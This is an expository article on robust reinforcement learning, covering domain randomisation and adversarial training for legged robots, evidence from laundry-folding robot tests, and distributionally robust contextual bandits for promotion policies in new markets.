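bonus = exp( −(ρ_left + ρ_right)² / 0.0625 )

The bonus is 1 when the ground fully supports both feet. It drops to 0.53 if a fifth of one sole hangs over the edge of a stair. During training, another network predicts where a foot in the air will land, so the bonus can change before the foot touches down.

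The policy transfers zero-shot, running on the robot's onboard computer with no further training. Yu and colleagues gave the robot 20 trials on each of six laboratory obstacles. It never failed on 15 cm stairs, up or down, or on a 40 cm platform, and it crossed an 80 cm gap 19 times. The other two obstacles were slightly beyond the training range, a 90 cm gap that the robot crossed 17 times and a 45 cm platform that it climbed 19 times. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

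Outdoors, the robot walked 1.3 km in 40 minutes over stairs, grass slopes and rough ground without a misstep. It also crossed perforated flooring, loose pallets and a slippery trolley, none of which were in its training. These were demonstrations, and the number of attempts was not reported.

Randomisation may not account for most of the method's performance. When Yu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time in simulation, performance fell most without the footing bonus or its predictions. They did not test a policy trained without randomisation.

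Robots don't always need to train on varied terrain to walk on it. *PACE* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that trained only on flat ground but coped with height changes in real-world tests. Its controller estimates disturbances every 3 milliseconds as the robot walks, so some of its robustness comes from reacting during deployment.

### From ANYmal to humanoids outdoors

*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) traces randomisation in robot learning to work on manipulation. In 2018, Tan and co-authors were among the first to apply it to legged robots. They varied mass, friction, motor strength and delay, as most projects still do.

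Several of the best-known later results used ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Hwangbo and co-authors taught it agile movements in 2019, and Lee and co-authors taught it to cross difficult terrain in 2020. In 2022, Miki and co-authors added measurements of the ground around the robot. A team used their controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot contest held underground. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the controller's real-world failures as rare but gives no count.

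Two-legged robots progressed in a similar way. In 2021, Siekmann and co-authors reported that the robot Cassie could climb stairs without vision. Radosavovic and co-authors later got a humanoid to walk stably outdoors over long distances. Engineers also began to randomise the cameras as controllers came to use them.

Four-legged robots can now also cover long distances. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that one ran the distance in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge. This is evidence of endurance and efficiency more than of robustness to new ground.

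### Adversarial training and randomisation on the same robot

Few studies compare adversarial training with plain randomisation on physical robots. The most direct comparison, in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), used a Unitree G1 humanoid.

Their adversary can falsify the robot's sensor readings and its map of the ground, alter its actions, and change its motor torques and feedback gains. It earns reward when the robot falls, tilts or shakes, but pays a fixed price λ for every step on which it attacks:

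adversary's objective = expected damage − λ · (number of steps attacked)

Because of the penalty, the adversary mostly leaves the robot alone on flat ground and attacks when the robot is about to climb a stair. Training alternates between the policy and the adversary, as in RARL, starting with a policy that has already been trained.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of disturbance, with the same size limits, in randomised and adversarial training. In simulation, the randomised policy succeeded in 94.4% of trials under random disturbances and in none under the learned attacks. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 97.4% of trials under random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned attacks. It also followed speed commands slightly better when there were no disturbances.

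They then tested both policies on the physical robot, with 20 trials on each terrain.

| Terrain | Randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The robot failed 36 times in 100 trials with randomisation and 10 times with adversarial training. The differences on slopes and stairs are unlikely to be due to chance. Those on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance, though the robot failed less often with adversarial training on all five terrains. Many of the randomised policy's falls happened at thin ridges between terrains, which the robot's map often missed. Adversarial training falsified the map, which may have prepared the other policy for such errors.

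This is good evidence for one adversarial method on one robot, but it doesn't isolate the adversary's effect, because the adversarially trained policy may also have had more training in total. It also doesn't test a formal worst-case guarantee, because the adversary was trained to make the robot fall with little intervention, and the ground outside wasn't drawn from a defined uncertainty set.

Cha and colleagues improved on ordinary randomisation without any adversary. They argue that changing a simulator's mass or friction has the same effect as adding some extra torque at each joint, but the simulator's equations restrict which torques are possible. A simulator with rigid joints can't produce the effect of springy ones, however widely its settings vary. Their method adds the extra torque directly:

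torque in the simulator = policy's torque + f(state)

Here f is a small neural network with random weights. The simulator draws new weights for each episode and never trains them. The extra torque can reach 50 newton-metres. It depends on the robot's posture and movement, as the error from a springy joint would. Half of the simulated robots get no extra torque, so that the policy can also learn a normal gait.

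On the laboratory floor, TOCABI followed commands about equally well with this method and with ordinary randomisation. On a gym mat 6 cm thick, the robot fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomisation, each from a different random seed, but crossed the mat with every policy trained with the random networks. An earlier method that adds simpler random forces had mixed results.

The mat test supports training with a wider variety of disturbances, which is different from training for the worst one. The two approaches could be combined, but neither study compares an adversary to random networks of this kind.

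### Searching for the disturbance that topples a robot

An adversary can also test a finished controller. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to topple ANYmal in simulation. They first tested a simple controller that walks without seeing the ground. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 100 newtons sideways.

The learned adversary toppled the robot every time, while four standard tests with random or constant pushes of the same size never did in 1,000 trials. A robot can therefore pass a thousand trials and still have a weakness if the sequence of pushes that topples it is rare.

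People are also poor at finding sequences that topple the robot. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot using joysticks, and gave each of them five minutes. Only three succeeded. The quickest of them took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for a learned adversary under similar limits.

Shi and colleagues had to base the adversary's reward on falling. When they gave it the negative of the robot's reward, as RARL does, it failed to topple the robot. A fall ends the episode with a reward of zero, but a robot that keeps staggering can collect penalties and end up with a lower total. For any worst-case method that uses an ordinary walking reward, the environment with the lowest return may therefore not be the one in which the robot falls.

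They then attacked Miki and co-authors' controller from the underground contest. The adversary could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading by up to 3 degrees, and push on its feet with up to 15 newtons. It could vary each attack only gradually. No single type of attack toppled the robot, but any two together did.

The result also held on the physical robot. With false commands and tilt errors of up to 3 degrees, the real ANYmal lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test before the robot hit the ground. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed upright, as it did in simulation.

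Errors of this size do occur. When ANYmal crossed flat indoor ground, its tilt estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees. Unlike real errors, however, the adversary's errors are timed for the worst moment, based on what the robot is doing. The attack proves that a dangerous sequence exists, but doesn't show how often a robot would encounter one.

Such attacks can help to repair a controller. Shi and colleagues trained Miki and co-authors' controller further, and 5% of the time they replaced its random disturbances with the adversary's. A new adversary then failed to topple it, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s. With the retrained controller, the robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, both of which had unbalanced it before, though the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

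A repair may fix only the weakness that the adversary found. In one experiment, the researchers trained the simple controller against pushes from one side, and a new adversary then toppled it by pushing from the other. A second round of training fixed that weakness too, but more rounds cannot prove that no weaknesses remain. The same approach also toppled a simulated robot whose controller plans its movements from a physical model, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

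### When preparation makes a robot slow

A common objection to wide ranges is that they produce slow or overly cautious gaits. For example, a robot walking at 1 m/s needs at least 26 cm to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2, but only 4 cm at 1.25. If it can't tell the two floors apart, it has to walk on both as if they were slippery.

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, measured this effect on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.05, CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of episodes, which equals the lowest average return an adversary could cause by making any episodes up to 20 times as likely.

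The method maximises the average return while keeping the conditional value at risk (CVaR) above a minimum, which is raised as the policy improves during training. All the policies were trained on flat ground with the same modest randomisation of sensor noise and joint control. The table shows how often the physical robot succeeded.

| Ground | Most cautious (α = 0.05) | Less cautious (α = 0.25) | Ordinary PPO |
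|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden soft cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

On the flat floor, the most cautious policy took 18 seconds on average and ordinary PPO took 12. On the ramp, the cautious policy took such short steps that it couldn't climb in about 30% of trials. Ordinary PPO moved faster but often lost its balance. Moderate caution worked best on the ramp, and strong caution on the turf.

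These percentages are approximate at best. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials in each case, which can't give a success rate of 55%, 70% or 85%. The pattern also appeared in simulation, where the most cautious policy had nearly twice ordinary PPO's average return when commands arrived late, while PPO did better on a steep incline.

Cha and colleagues' results are less clear. In one simulation with normal settings, a randomised policy commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s averaged 0.42 m/s, while their own method averaged 0.83 m/s. In another test at the same commanded speed, however, the randomised policy's typical error was only 0.20 m/s.

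Adversarial training can cause the same trouble. When Zhang and colleagues let their adversary attack at every step, the resulting policy did worse than a randomised one in undisturbed simulation. Penalising the adversary for each attack reduced this loss in performance. Too large a penalty also hurt, because the adversary then attacked so rarely that the policy learned little from it.

One remedy is to measure the robot and use narrower ranges. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) calls accurate torque limits critical for zero-shot transfer. The researchers ran a first policy on the robot, replayed the same commands in simulation, and adjusted the simulated limits until the movements matched, using the Wasserstein distance to measure the mismatch. A single round of calibrating only the knees was enough.

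Another approach is to learn a model of the motors, or of the simulator's errors, from recordings of the robot. The policy then doesn't have to work with every motor the robot might have had. Cha and colleagues point out that this can take a lot of data, and that some versions need torque sensors the robot may lack or a policy that already partly works. A model of the motors also doesn't prepare the robot for unfamiliar ground.

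Engineers can also delay the randomisation until the robot walks well. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* starts with no variation and widens the ranges as performance improves. *Keeping Jerk in Check* (2026) adds heavy randomisation and a model of delayed motors only after the first stage of training has converged. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains a humanoid on flat ground for the first half of one training phase, so that it can copy human movement closely, and then adds rough terrain.

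In *HuMBLE*, the first policy moved a real Unitree G1's ankles too stiffly. Training on rough, more varied terrain reduced the stiffness and improved the gait, so more variation doesn't always make a gait worse. A policy that can recognise the ground it is on can also move less cautiously. Rapid motor adaptation is based on this idea and estimates such conditions while the robot walks.

### Falls in public

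Humanoid races have produced many videos of falls, but the published counts mostly cover finishers. Twenty-one robots entered the Beijing half marathon in April 2025. Engadget's *A bunch of robots ran a half-marathon alongside humans* (2025) reports that only four finished within the time limit. Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026) reports that six finished in all.

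Some of the 15 robots that didn't finish had hardware faults rather than failures of robustness. Engadget's report describes one robot falling at the starting line, another losing its head, and a third collapsing and breaking into pieces. Mukherjee also mentions overheating. The lost head and the overheating are hardware faults. The fall at the start may have been a failure of balance, but the causes of the fall and the collapse are unknown.

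Finishing the race is also an imperfect measure, because human operators ran with the robots and teams could change batteries and even substitute another robot for a time penalty. The winning robot used three batteries.

More than 100 robots took part in the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026. The winner, built by the phone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. Jacobs (2026), in *Humanoid robots race past humans to set Beijing half-marathon record*, reports that the robot crashed into a railing metres from the finish and that people had to help it up.

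Semafor's *China’s robot half marathon shows off humanoid advances* (2026) describes the winner as remotely controlled, while Mukherjee describes it as autonomous, so the crash could be an operator's mistake or a navigation error. Neither would be evidence that a walking policy failed on unfamiliar ground.

The same uncertainty applies to a Unitree H1 that veered off course and crashed after a sprint in Beijing that August (Mullick, 2026, *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*). Later that month, Randolph reported in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that two robots had beaten Usain Bolt's 100-metre record but probably couldn't cope with the real world. A running track is flat and predictable, so a record sprint is little evidence of how a robot would handle gravel or stairs.

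## Folding laundry in unfamiliar homes

A simulator can turn one floor into another by changing a few numbers, such as friction and slope. Laundry is harder to describe with so few numbers. The position of a mug standing on a table takes three, two for its place and one for the direction of its handle. A shirt lands in a new shape every time someone drops it, and describing that shape with a grid of 50 by 50 points takes 7,500 numbers, three for each point.

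A crumpled shirt hides much of its own surface from a camera. *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) lists this self-occlusion and the complex way cloth moves among the reasons garments are hard for robots to handle. According to Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?*, however, robots often learn from pictures of unwrinkled clothes lying flat, with every sleeve and collar visible.

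### A new shape or a new fabric

In a Markov decision process, a shirt that lies differently is usually a new state, not a new environment. The shirt's shape is part of the state, and the probability of each next shape, given the current shape and the robot's action, may not have changed. An exact solution of the Bellman equation, robust or not, includes an action for every shape, but a learned policy has good actions only for shapes that resemble those it was trained on. The laundry failure that Zhou and colleagues warn about is therefore closer to covariate shift than to dynamics shift. Enlarging the uncertainty set around the transition probabilities doesn't by itself add new shapes to the policy's training.

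A new fabric changes the dynamics, because denim and silk can lie in the same shape but respond differently to the same pull. A designer could include such differences in an uncertainty set by varying weight, stiffness and friction, but this helps only if the simulator reproduces fabric well. Some simulators treat cloth as masses joined by springs, and Knowable Magazine notes that such models often miss the complexity of real clothing.

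A robot can make up for some of this by watching the cloth as it folds. In 2024, Longhini and co-authors had a robot fold a cloth in half and scored how well the two halves overlapped, with 1 for a perfect match. A movement planned in advance scored 0.41. Their method, AdaFold, which repeatedly checked the cloth and adjusted the movement, scored 0.83. Both scores are for a plain rectangle, the easiest shape to fold.

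### From towels to crumpled shirts

The laundry warning quoted by Wang and colleagues cites the towel-folding robot that Maitin-Shepard, Abbeel and their team built at Berkeley in 2010. According to Ness (2010), in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*, the robot picked a towel from a heap and turned it slowly in front of two cameras, first with one arm and then with the other, until it found two adjacent corners. It then folded the towel on a flat surface, smoothing it after each fold.

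The method used no reinforcement learning and was designed for towels that lie differently each time. Any crumpled towel hangs in roughly the same shape when held by two adjacent corners, and standard techniques can do the rest. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials on towels it had not handled before, which varied in size, material and appearance. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, but it is evidence against the claim it is cited to support.

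The approach was slow. Avigal and colleagues say early systems of this kind took 10 to 20 minutes per garment. The approach also depended on finding a towel's corners, and a shirt has no equally simple landmarks.

Later researchers turned to learning. In *Learning Arbitrary-Goal Fabric Folding with One Hour of Real Robot Experience*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2020) used offline Q-learning on 300 random folds of a tea towel, each taking about 12 seconds. They rotated and rescaled the camera images so that the network could learn from each fold about folds in other directions and of other lengths. In half of the examples, they also replaced the goal with the shape the towel ended up in, so that even a random fold could earn a reward. The robot could then make folds from goal pictures that were not in its training data, but every test started with a towel flat and centred.

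Lee and colleagues worked on a real robot partly because simulating cloth was slow and computationally demanding. They cite an earlier project by Hoque and co-authors, in which policies trained with domain randomisation transferred to a physical robot for smoothing cloth but not for folding it.

Avigal and colleagues returned to making the garment's shape predictable before folding it. Their two-armed robot learned from 4,300 real actions, some of them annotated by people. It received a reward when a fling, a drag or another movement spread the garment out more or made it smoother. Once a classifier rated the garment smooth enough, the robot folded it along lines the user specified. It successfully folded randomly crumpled garments 93% of the time, in less than two minutes on average. It also handled new garments of different colours, shapes and stiffness.

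### What recent tests count as success

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 have folded clothes in more demanding tests. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that improves by practising on real robots. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an entry to the LeHome Challenge, a folding competition with a simulated round and a final on physical robots. *ACT-2 Preview* (Sunday, 2026) presents the model that controls Memo, a mobile home robot made by the company Sunday.

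| Test | How the garment starts | What counts as success | What is new to the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, T-shirts and shorts | In a basket | Folded and stacked within 200 seconds | No new home | Over 90% |
| Physical Intelligence, one orange T-shirt | Flat, always in the same position | Folded within 200 seconds, collar facing up | Nothing | 97% |
| LeHome, simulation | Flat on a table | Every measured distance between points on the garment within its limit | 8 of every 20 garments | 79.6% |
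| LeHome, physical final | Flat on a table | Points from a jury, with credit for partial folds | The robot and its surroundings, and some garments | 865 of 1,080 points |
| ACT-2 | Crumpled, in a pile or basket | Folded and stacked without help | Rooms, beds and lighting | 99.1% |

Only ACT-2 has a measured success rate in unfamiliar homes. Sunday used the same fixed model in every home, with no data or demonstrations from those homes and no further training. The robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts on nine types of garment, in a median time of 2 minutes and 13 seconds. Sunday left out socks, bras and underwear, which people usually pair, sort or hang.

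A fold didn't have to be neat to pass Sunday's test, but the company scored neatness separately. Graders took off one star for each type of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line, and 98.3% of the completed folds got four or five stars out of five. In LeHome's simulated round, a fold that looked almost right failed if one distance was slightly over its limit, so the gap between 79.6% and 99.1% is weak evidence of which policy folds better.

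Sunday reports a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is what you would get from 785 independent attempts. But attempts in the same home share a bed, a room and often the lighting, so failures may cluster in particular homes. If so, the uncertainty about the next home is larger than 0.3 points.

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence report a demonstration in which their robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Their measured tests, however, used fixed two-armed stations.

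### A training loop built on the robot's own attempts

Physical Intelligence's model starts by imitating tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, and then demonstrations of the task at hand. In an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a robot challenge says he learned on a visit that the company's robots have no force sensors. They have to judge a fabric mainly by how it looks and moves.

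Practice then improves the policy through a method called RECAP, which repeats five steps:

1. Robots attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and corrects the mistake.
2. A second neural network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict the remaining reward. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt ends with a large extra penalty. For a successful attempt, the value is therefore minus the number of steps left.
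3. The value function gives each action an advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected: advantage = reward over the next few steps + value afterwards − value before.
4. The software labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold, and negative otherwise. It always labels the operator's corrections positive.
5. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.

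Suppose the value function predicts that a shirt needs 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot had dropped a sleeve and the second prediction had been 320, the advantage would be −50 − 320 + 300 = −70.

During normal work, the software always sets the label to positive, so the policy produces the kind of action that went better than expected in training. Bad attempts are still useful because they teach the policy which actions belong under the negative label. Each round of training restarts from the pretrained model and uses all the data collected for the task, which keeps errors from building up across rounds.

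Amin and colleagues had four robots practice folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without any human corrections. The first round raised the success rate to over 90%, and the two rounds together raised the number of garments folded per hour by 50%. Practice helped more on a harder task, folding a button-up shirt within 500 seconds, where it more than doubled the number of shirts folded per hour and cut failures by about half.

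The orange T-shirt test was narrower. The shirt always started in the same position, from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts almost eliminated this fault. This is good evidence that practice can fix a known mistake, but not that the improvement would carry over to other shirts or rooms.

RECAP maximises the average reward over the attempts, not the worst-case reward over a set of possible environments. Its theory uses a divergence, such as the KL divergence, to keep the new policy close to the old one rather than to define such a set. Staying close to the old policy does not protect against an unfamiliar fabric.

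### From a simulator to someone else's robot

Larchenko's entry for LeHome started from π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and used RECAP's labels in a simulator. It also picked training examples with probability proportional to e^A, where A is the example's advantage, limited to between −2 and 2. An example at the upper limit was therefore about 55 times as likely to be picked as one at the lower limit.

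For most garments, the simulated robot earned half of its reward for reaching an intermediate fold and the rest for finishing. If the attempt failed, the robot lost any reward it had already earned. Without this rule, a policy could earn reward for folding one sleeve neatly even if it left the rest of the shirt crumpled.

The entry ranked first among 62 teams in simulation, 6.1 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. Success ranged from 70% on short-sleeved tops to 93.5% on shorts. Larchenko found that performance was only slightly lower on unseen garments than on familiar ones. Some failures came from the simulator's simplified physics, which occasionally let cloth slip out of the gripper. Others happened because the policy had learned from clean demonstrations and couldn't recover when a mistake left the garment in an unfamiliar shape.

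The policy did not work zero-shot on a physical robot. Larchenko found one likely reason by changing how the software shrank the camera images. Shrinking them in two stages instead of one made a barely visible difference but significantly lowered success in the simulator, because the policy had come to depend on fine details of the simulated images. Chen and colleagues' battery test suggests a similar weakness in π0.5, since blur hurt performance far more than changed gravity did.

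For the final, Larchenko had a little over a week and no access to the robot that the judges would use. The policy trained further on a mixture of data:

| Source | Attempts | Share of each training batch |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' demonstrations on a physical robot | 500 | 60% |
| Larchenko's own robot, including corrections | 792 | 30% |
| Successful simulated attempts, heavily altered | 1,723 | 10% |

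The alterations changed the colours, lighting, table texture and camera positions. Larchenko also occasionally moved the cameras and changed the lighting around the home robot so the policy could not rely on one arrangement.

This last stage used imitation learning because the physical robot had no reward signal. Human corrections replaced advantages. When Larchenko took over from a failing policy, the correction got the highest weight in training. The weight of the policy's actions fell to zero over the five seconds before the takeover, since those actions had probably caused the failure.

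The entry came second in the final with 865 points, behind the winner's 895. The winner had placed sixth in the simulation, and the team that placed second in the simulation came sixth in the final with 470 points. Simulation rankings were a poor predictor of rankings on a physical robot, though the final also changed the scoring and let teams use new data.

### Where the robustness came from

The evidence is best for varied training data. Sunday pretrained several versions of its model on different amounts of data, collected from people wearing or using the company's recording equipment, then gave every version the same final training. Each success rate in the table comes from 50 attempts. "Unfamiliar" covers environments, objects and arrangements absent from the final training.

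| Share of pretraining data used | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

With 50 attempts per figure, the differences among the last few rows could be due to chance, but the rise from 14% to 90% could not. The version without pretraining folded almost perfectly in familiar conditions but failed six times out of seven elsewhere, which supports Zhou and colleagues' warning better than the towel robot did. However, this version may not be an example of reinforcement learning, because Sunday left the details of its final training to a later article.

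The quality of the data mattered as well as the amount. In another comparison, a model trained on a carefully chosen half of the data succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 64.1% for one trained on a random half. Sunday also found that after full pretraining, a single demonstration was enough to teach the model a new way of folding, which it then used on a garment absent from that training. This worked for all four folding techniques Sunday tried.

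Recovering from mistakes probably helped too, but its contribution is harder to measure. ACT-2 can pick up a garment that has fallen on the floor and keep folding after someone disturbs it, and its success rate includes attempts that needed a retry. Larchenko found that only human corrections on the physical robot reliably taught this behaviour. Adding random variation to the simulated policy's movements, so that it would discover recoveries itself, mostly made it worse. Amin and colleagues likewise use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and leave speed and finer details to the robot's own practice. None of the three compared otherwise identical policies with and without recovery data.

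Randomised simulation was not enough to transfer Larchenko's policy to a physical robot. Heavier randomisation later made simulated attempts usable as training data, but they made up only a tenth of each batch. Larchenko credits the altered images and changing camera positions with making the policy unusually tolerant of small shifts in the set-up. This is plausible, since Larchenko worked with the robot daily, but Larchenko acknowledges running few controlled comparisons.

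None of the three systems used worst-case optimisation. The closest thing to it is a rule in Larchenko's simulated training that chose demonstrations and corrections more often for garments with a low success rate:

weight of a garment = e^(3 · (1 − success rate))

A garment that the policy folded half the time got about 3.3 times the weight of one it folded 90% of the time. The weighting has the same form as the worst distribution in a KL set, which multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−V/α), with the success rate as the value V and α = 1/3. The resemblance is limited because the rule changes only the mix of garments, not the physics of the cloth, and because Larchenko chose the number 3 without reference to any radius. The rule gives no guarantee for a garment outside the training set.

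Larchenko's preparation for the final also involved a tradeoff like that of robust training, which gives up some performance in ordinary conditions to do better in hard ones. Much of the practice on the physical robot went into difficult starting positions, but those in the final were mostly easier. Larchenko suspects that practising clean folds from easy starts would have earned a higher score.

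### Other chores and a simulator for one home

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reports that a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. This doesn't mean that household robots in general can cope with a new home. The survey found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new objects, places or tasks, and it advises against assuming transfer unless a test shows it. Laundry and tidying were its two exceptions among household chores. For tidying, π0.5 had trained on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it came close to a model trained in the test homes themselves, although it often needed more than one try.

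Rivière and Denain rated laundry folding as "validated in lab", the third of their five levels. The largest commercial use they found was by DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, with 99% passing a quality check. Towels for a laundry firm are nearly identical, so this shows that the robot is reliable over time but shows little about how well it handles varied laundry.

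ACT-2's results came out five months after the survey and make laundry a much stronger exception to the general finding, but they don't overturn it. Sunday's model is also learning to vacuum, make coffee and fasten zips, but the company had not yet tested those skills to the same standard.

A household robot may only need to work in its owner's home. MIT's *Precision home robots learn with real-to-sim-to-real* (2024) describes RialTo, a system built on that idea. The owner scans a room with a phone, and software turns the scan into a simulator. The policy first learns from a few demonstrations in the real room, then reinforcement learning in the simulator makes it more reliable before it returns to the real robot. The uncertainty then covers only what might change in one known room, which is much less than the variation across all possible homes.

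The researchers tested RialTo on six tasks, such as opening a toaster and putting a plate on a rack. They moved the objects, added visual distractions and physically disturbed the robot. RialTo did 67% better than imitation learning from the same number of demonstrations. Training took up to three days, which an owner might accept once but not after every change to the room. All six tasks used rigid objects, and MIT says deformable ones are still hard to simulate. A phone scan can record where the bed is but not how a shirt will move when the robot picks it up.

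## Taking a promotion policy into a new market

A retailer entering a new country also has only partial information. Census figures and market research describe the population, but not how people will respond to the retailer's coupons. When each customer gets a single offer, the problem is a contextual bandit, so the uncertainty set only has to describe which customers arrive and how they respond.

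### From the US to Europe

The standard example comes from *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020), a version of the paper by Si and colleagues. A firm has learned from its US sales which product to recommend to which customer, and now wants to enter Europe, where it has almost no sales data. If it reuses the US policy, it will be applying it to a different mix of customers. Customers of the same age, income and education may also want different things in the two markets. For instance, young, well-educated Americans may keep their files in the cloud, while similar people in a country with different privacy rules may prefer to buy a flash drive.

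Blanchet and colleagues propose training a robust policy on the US data for the opening period, rather than starting from scratch and learning as European sales come in. They argue that starting from scratch would waste the US data, although the two markets probably have a lot in common. Poor early offers may also drive customers away, which harms the firm's reputation and leaves fewer people to learn from. They note that online learning can complement the robust policy.

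The first reason applies only to a learner that ignores the old data. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that reuses old results while learning in the new setting. The method needs a known upper limit on how much each option's average reward may have changed, and the paper argues that no method can do without one. A firm that plans to keep learning therefore still has to judge how different Europe might be.

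### Reweighting the old log

Each record in the log holds what the firm knew about a customer, the offer it made and the reward, but not what the customer would have done with a different offer. To evaluate a new policy, one can keep only the records in which the old policy made the same offer that the new one would make. But the unweighted average reward in those records is misleading if the old policy favoured some customers.

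Suppose half of a retailer's 1,000 shoppers are regulars, who bring in $8 each with a coupon, and half are occasional shoppers, who bring in $5. The old policy sent coupons to 20% of the regulars and 80% of the others. The log then has coupon results for 100 regulars and 400 occasional shoppers, and their average is $5.60. If everyone had received a coupon, the average would have been $6.50. Weighting each record corrects this:

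weight = 1 / (probability that the old policy made this offer to this customer)

Each regular now counts five times and each occasional shopper 1.25 times, so each group counts as 500 people and the average is $6.50. Records where the two policies disagree get a weight of zero.

For the worst-case value, Blanchet and colleagues put the same weights into the dual form, which has a single unknown number α:

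W(α) = weighted average of e^(−reward/α)

worst-case value = max over α ≥ 0 of { −α · log W(α) − αδ }

At δ = 0.1, sending everyone a coupon has a worst-case value of about $5.84, because the adversary can reduce the share of regulars from 50% to about 28%. Blanchet and colleagues point out that another estimator, which puts the weights inside the exponential, doesn't converge to the right value however much data is logged.

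The algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest worst-case value, usually among simple rules such as short decision trees. It alternates between looking for the policy with the lowest W while α is fixed and updating α while the policy is fixed. The estimated worst-case value never falls from one round to the next, but the search may stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

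The method works only if the firm knows how likely the old policy was to make each offer, every offer had some chance of reaching every kind of customer, and the old choices depended only on information recorded in the log. If sales staff gave discounts to people who looked hesitant and nobody recorded the hesitation, the weights can't correct for it.

A case with normally distributed rewards shows which policies the method prefers. For each customer, the best robust policy picks the offer with the highest

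average reward − variance / (2α)

When α = 10, an offer that earns $5 on average with a standard deviation of $4 scores 4.20. An offer that earns $4.50 on average with a standard deviation of $1 scores 4.45, so the robust policy makes the second offer.

This preference for steady rewards is only loosely related to moving between markets. The reward from an offer on an expensive item that few people buy has high variance in every country, even if people everywhere respond to the offer in the same way. Under the KL set, the offer still counts as fragile, because a small divergence is enough to make its few sales even less frequent.

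### How the error shrinks with more data

Blanchet and colleagues measure the learned policy by its regret, how far its worst-case value falls short of the best worst-case value in the same class of policies. They prove that with n records the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the regret therefore takes four times as many records. The upper bound on regret does not depend on δ, so a retailer that wants protection against larger shifts doesn't need more data to get the same guarantee.

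The bound also grows with the variety of policies the algorithm may choose from. Its constants are so large that, for yes-or-no outcomes and an old policy that made some offers to one customer in nine, the theorem applies only to logs of more than 16 million people. The theorem therefore shows how the error shrinks but gives no useful figure for a log of ordinary size.

Prices are harder to handle than coupons because a price can take any value, and the log may contain no customer who saw exactly $103.50. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses sales at nearby prices and gives the closest ones the most weight. But two nearby prices can bring in very different revenue from the same customer, since someone who values a room at $100 will pay $99 but not $101. The method relies on customers' valuations being spread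 out smoothly, so that average revenue doesn't jump as the price changes.

Borrowing data from nearby prices slows learning. With n data points, the regret shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), or n^(−2/5) if the distribution of valuations is even smoother. Halving the regret takes about eight times as much data at the n^(−1/3) rate and nearly six times as much at the n^(−2/5) rate. The previous robust method's bound of n^(−1/4) implied that it would take sixteen times as much.

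### Choosing the radius

Blanchet and colleagues call the choice of δ more of a managerial decision than a scientific procedure, and suggest two ways to make it.

One way to choose the radius δ is to budget how much value the firm will give up for protection against a change in the market. The firm computes the best worst-case value for a range of radii and subtracts each from the best value when nothing changes. It then picks the largest δ for which the difference is within the budget. If the new market is the same as the old one, the firm loses no more than the budget compared with using the best policy for the old market.

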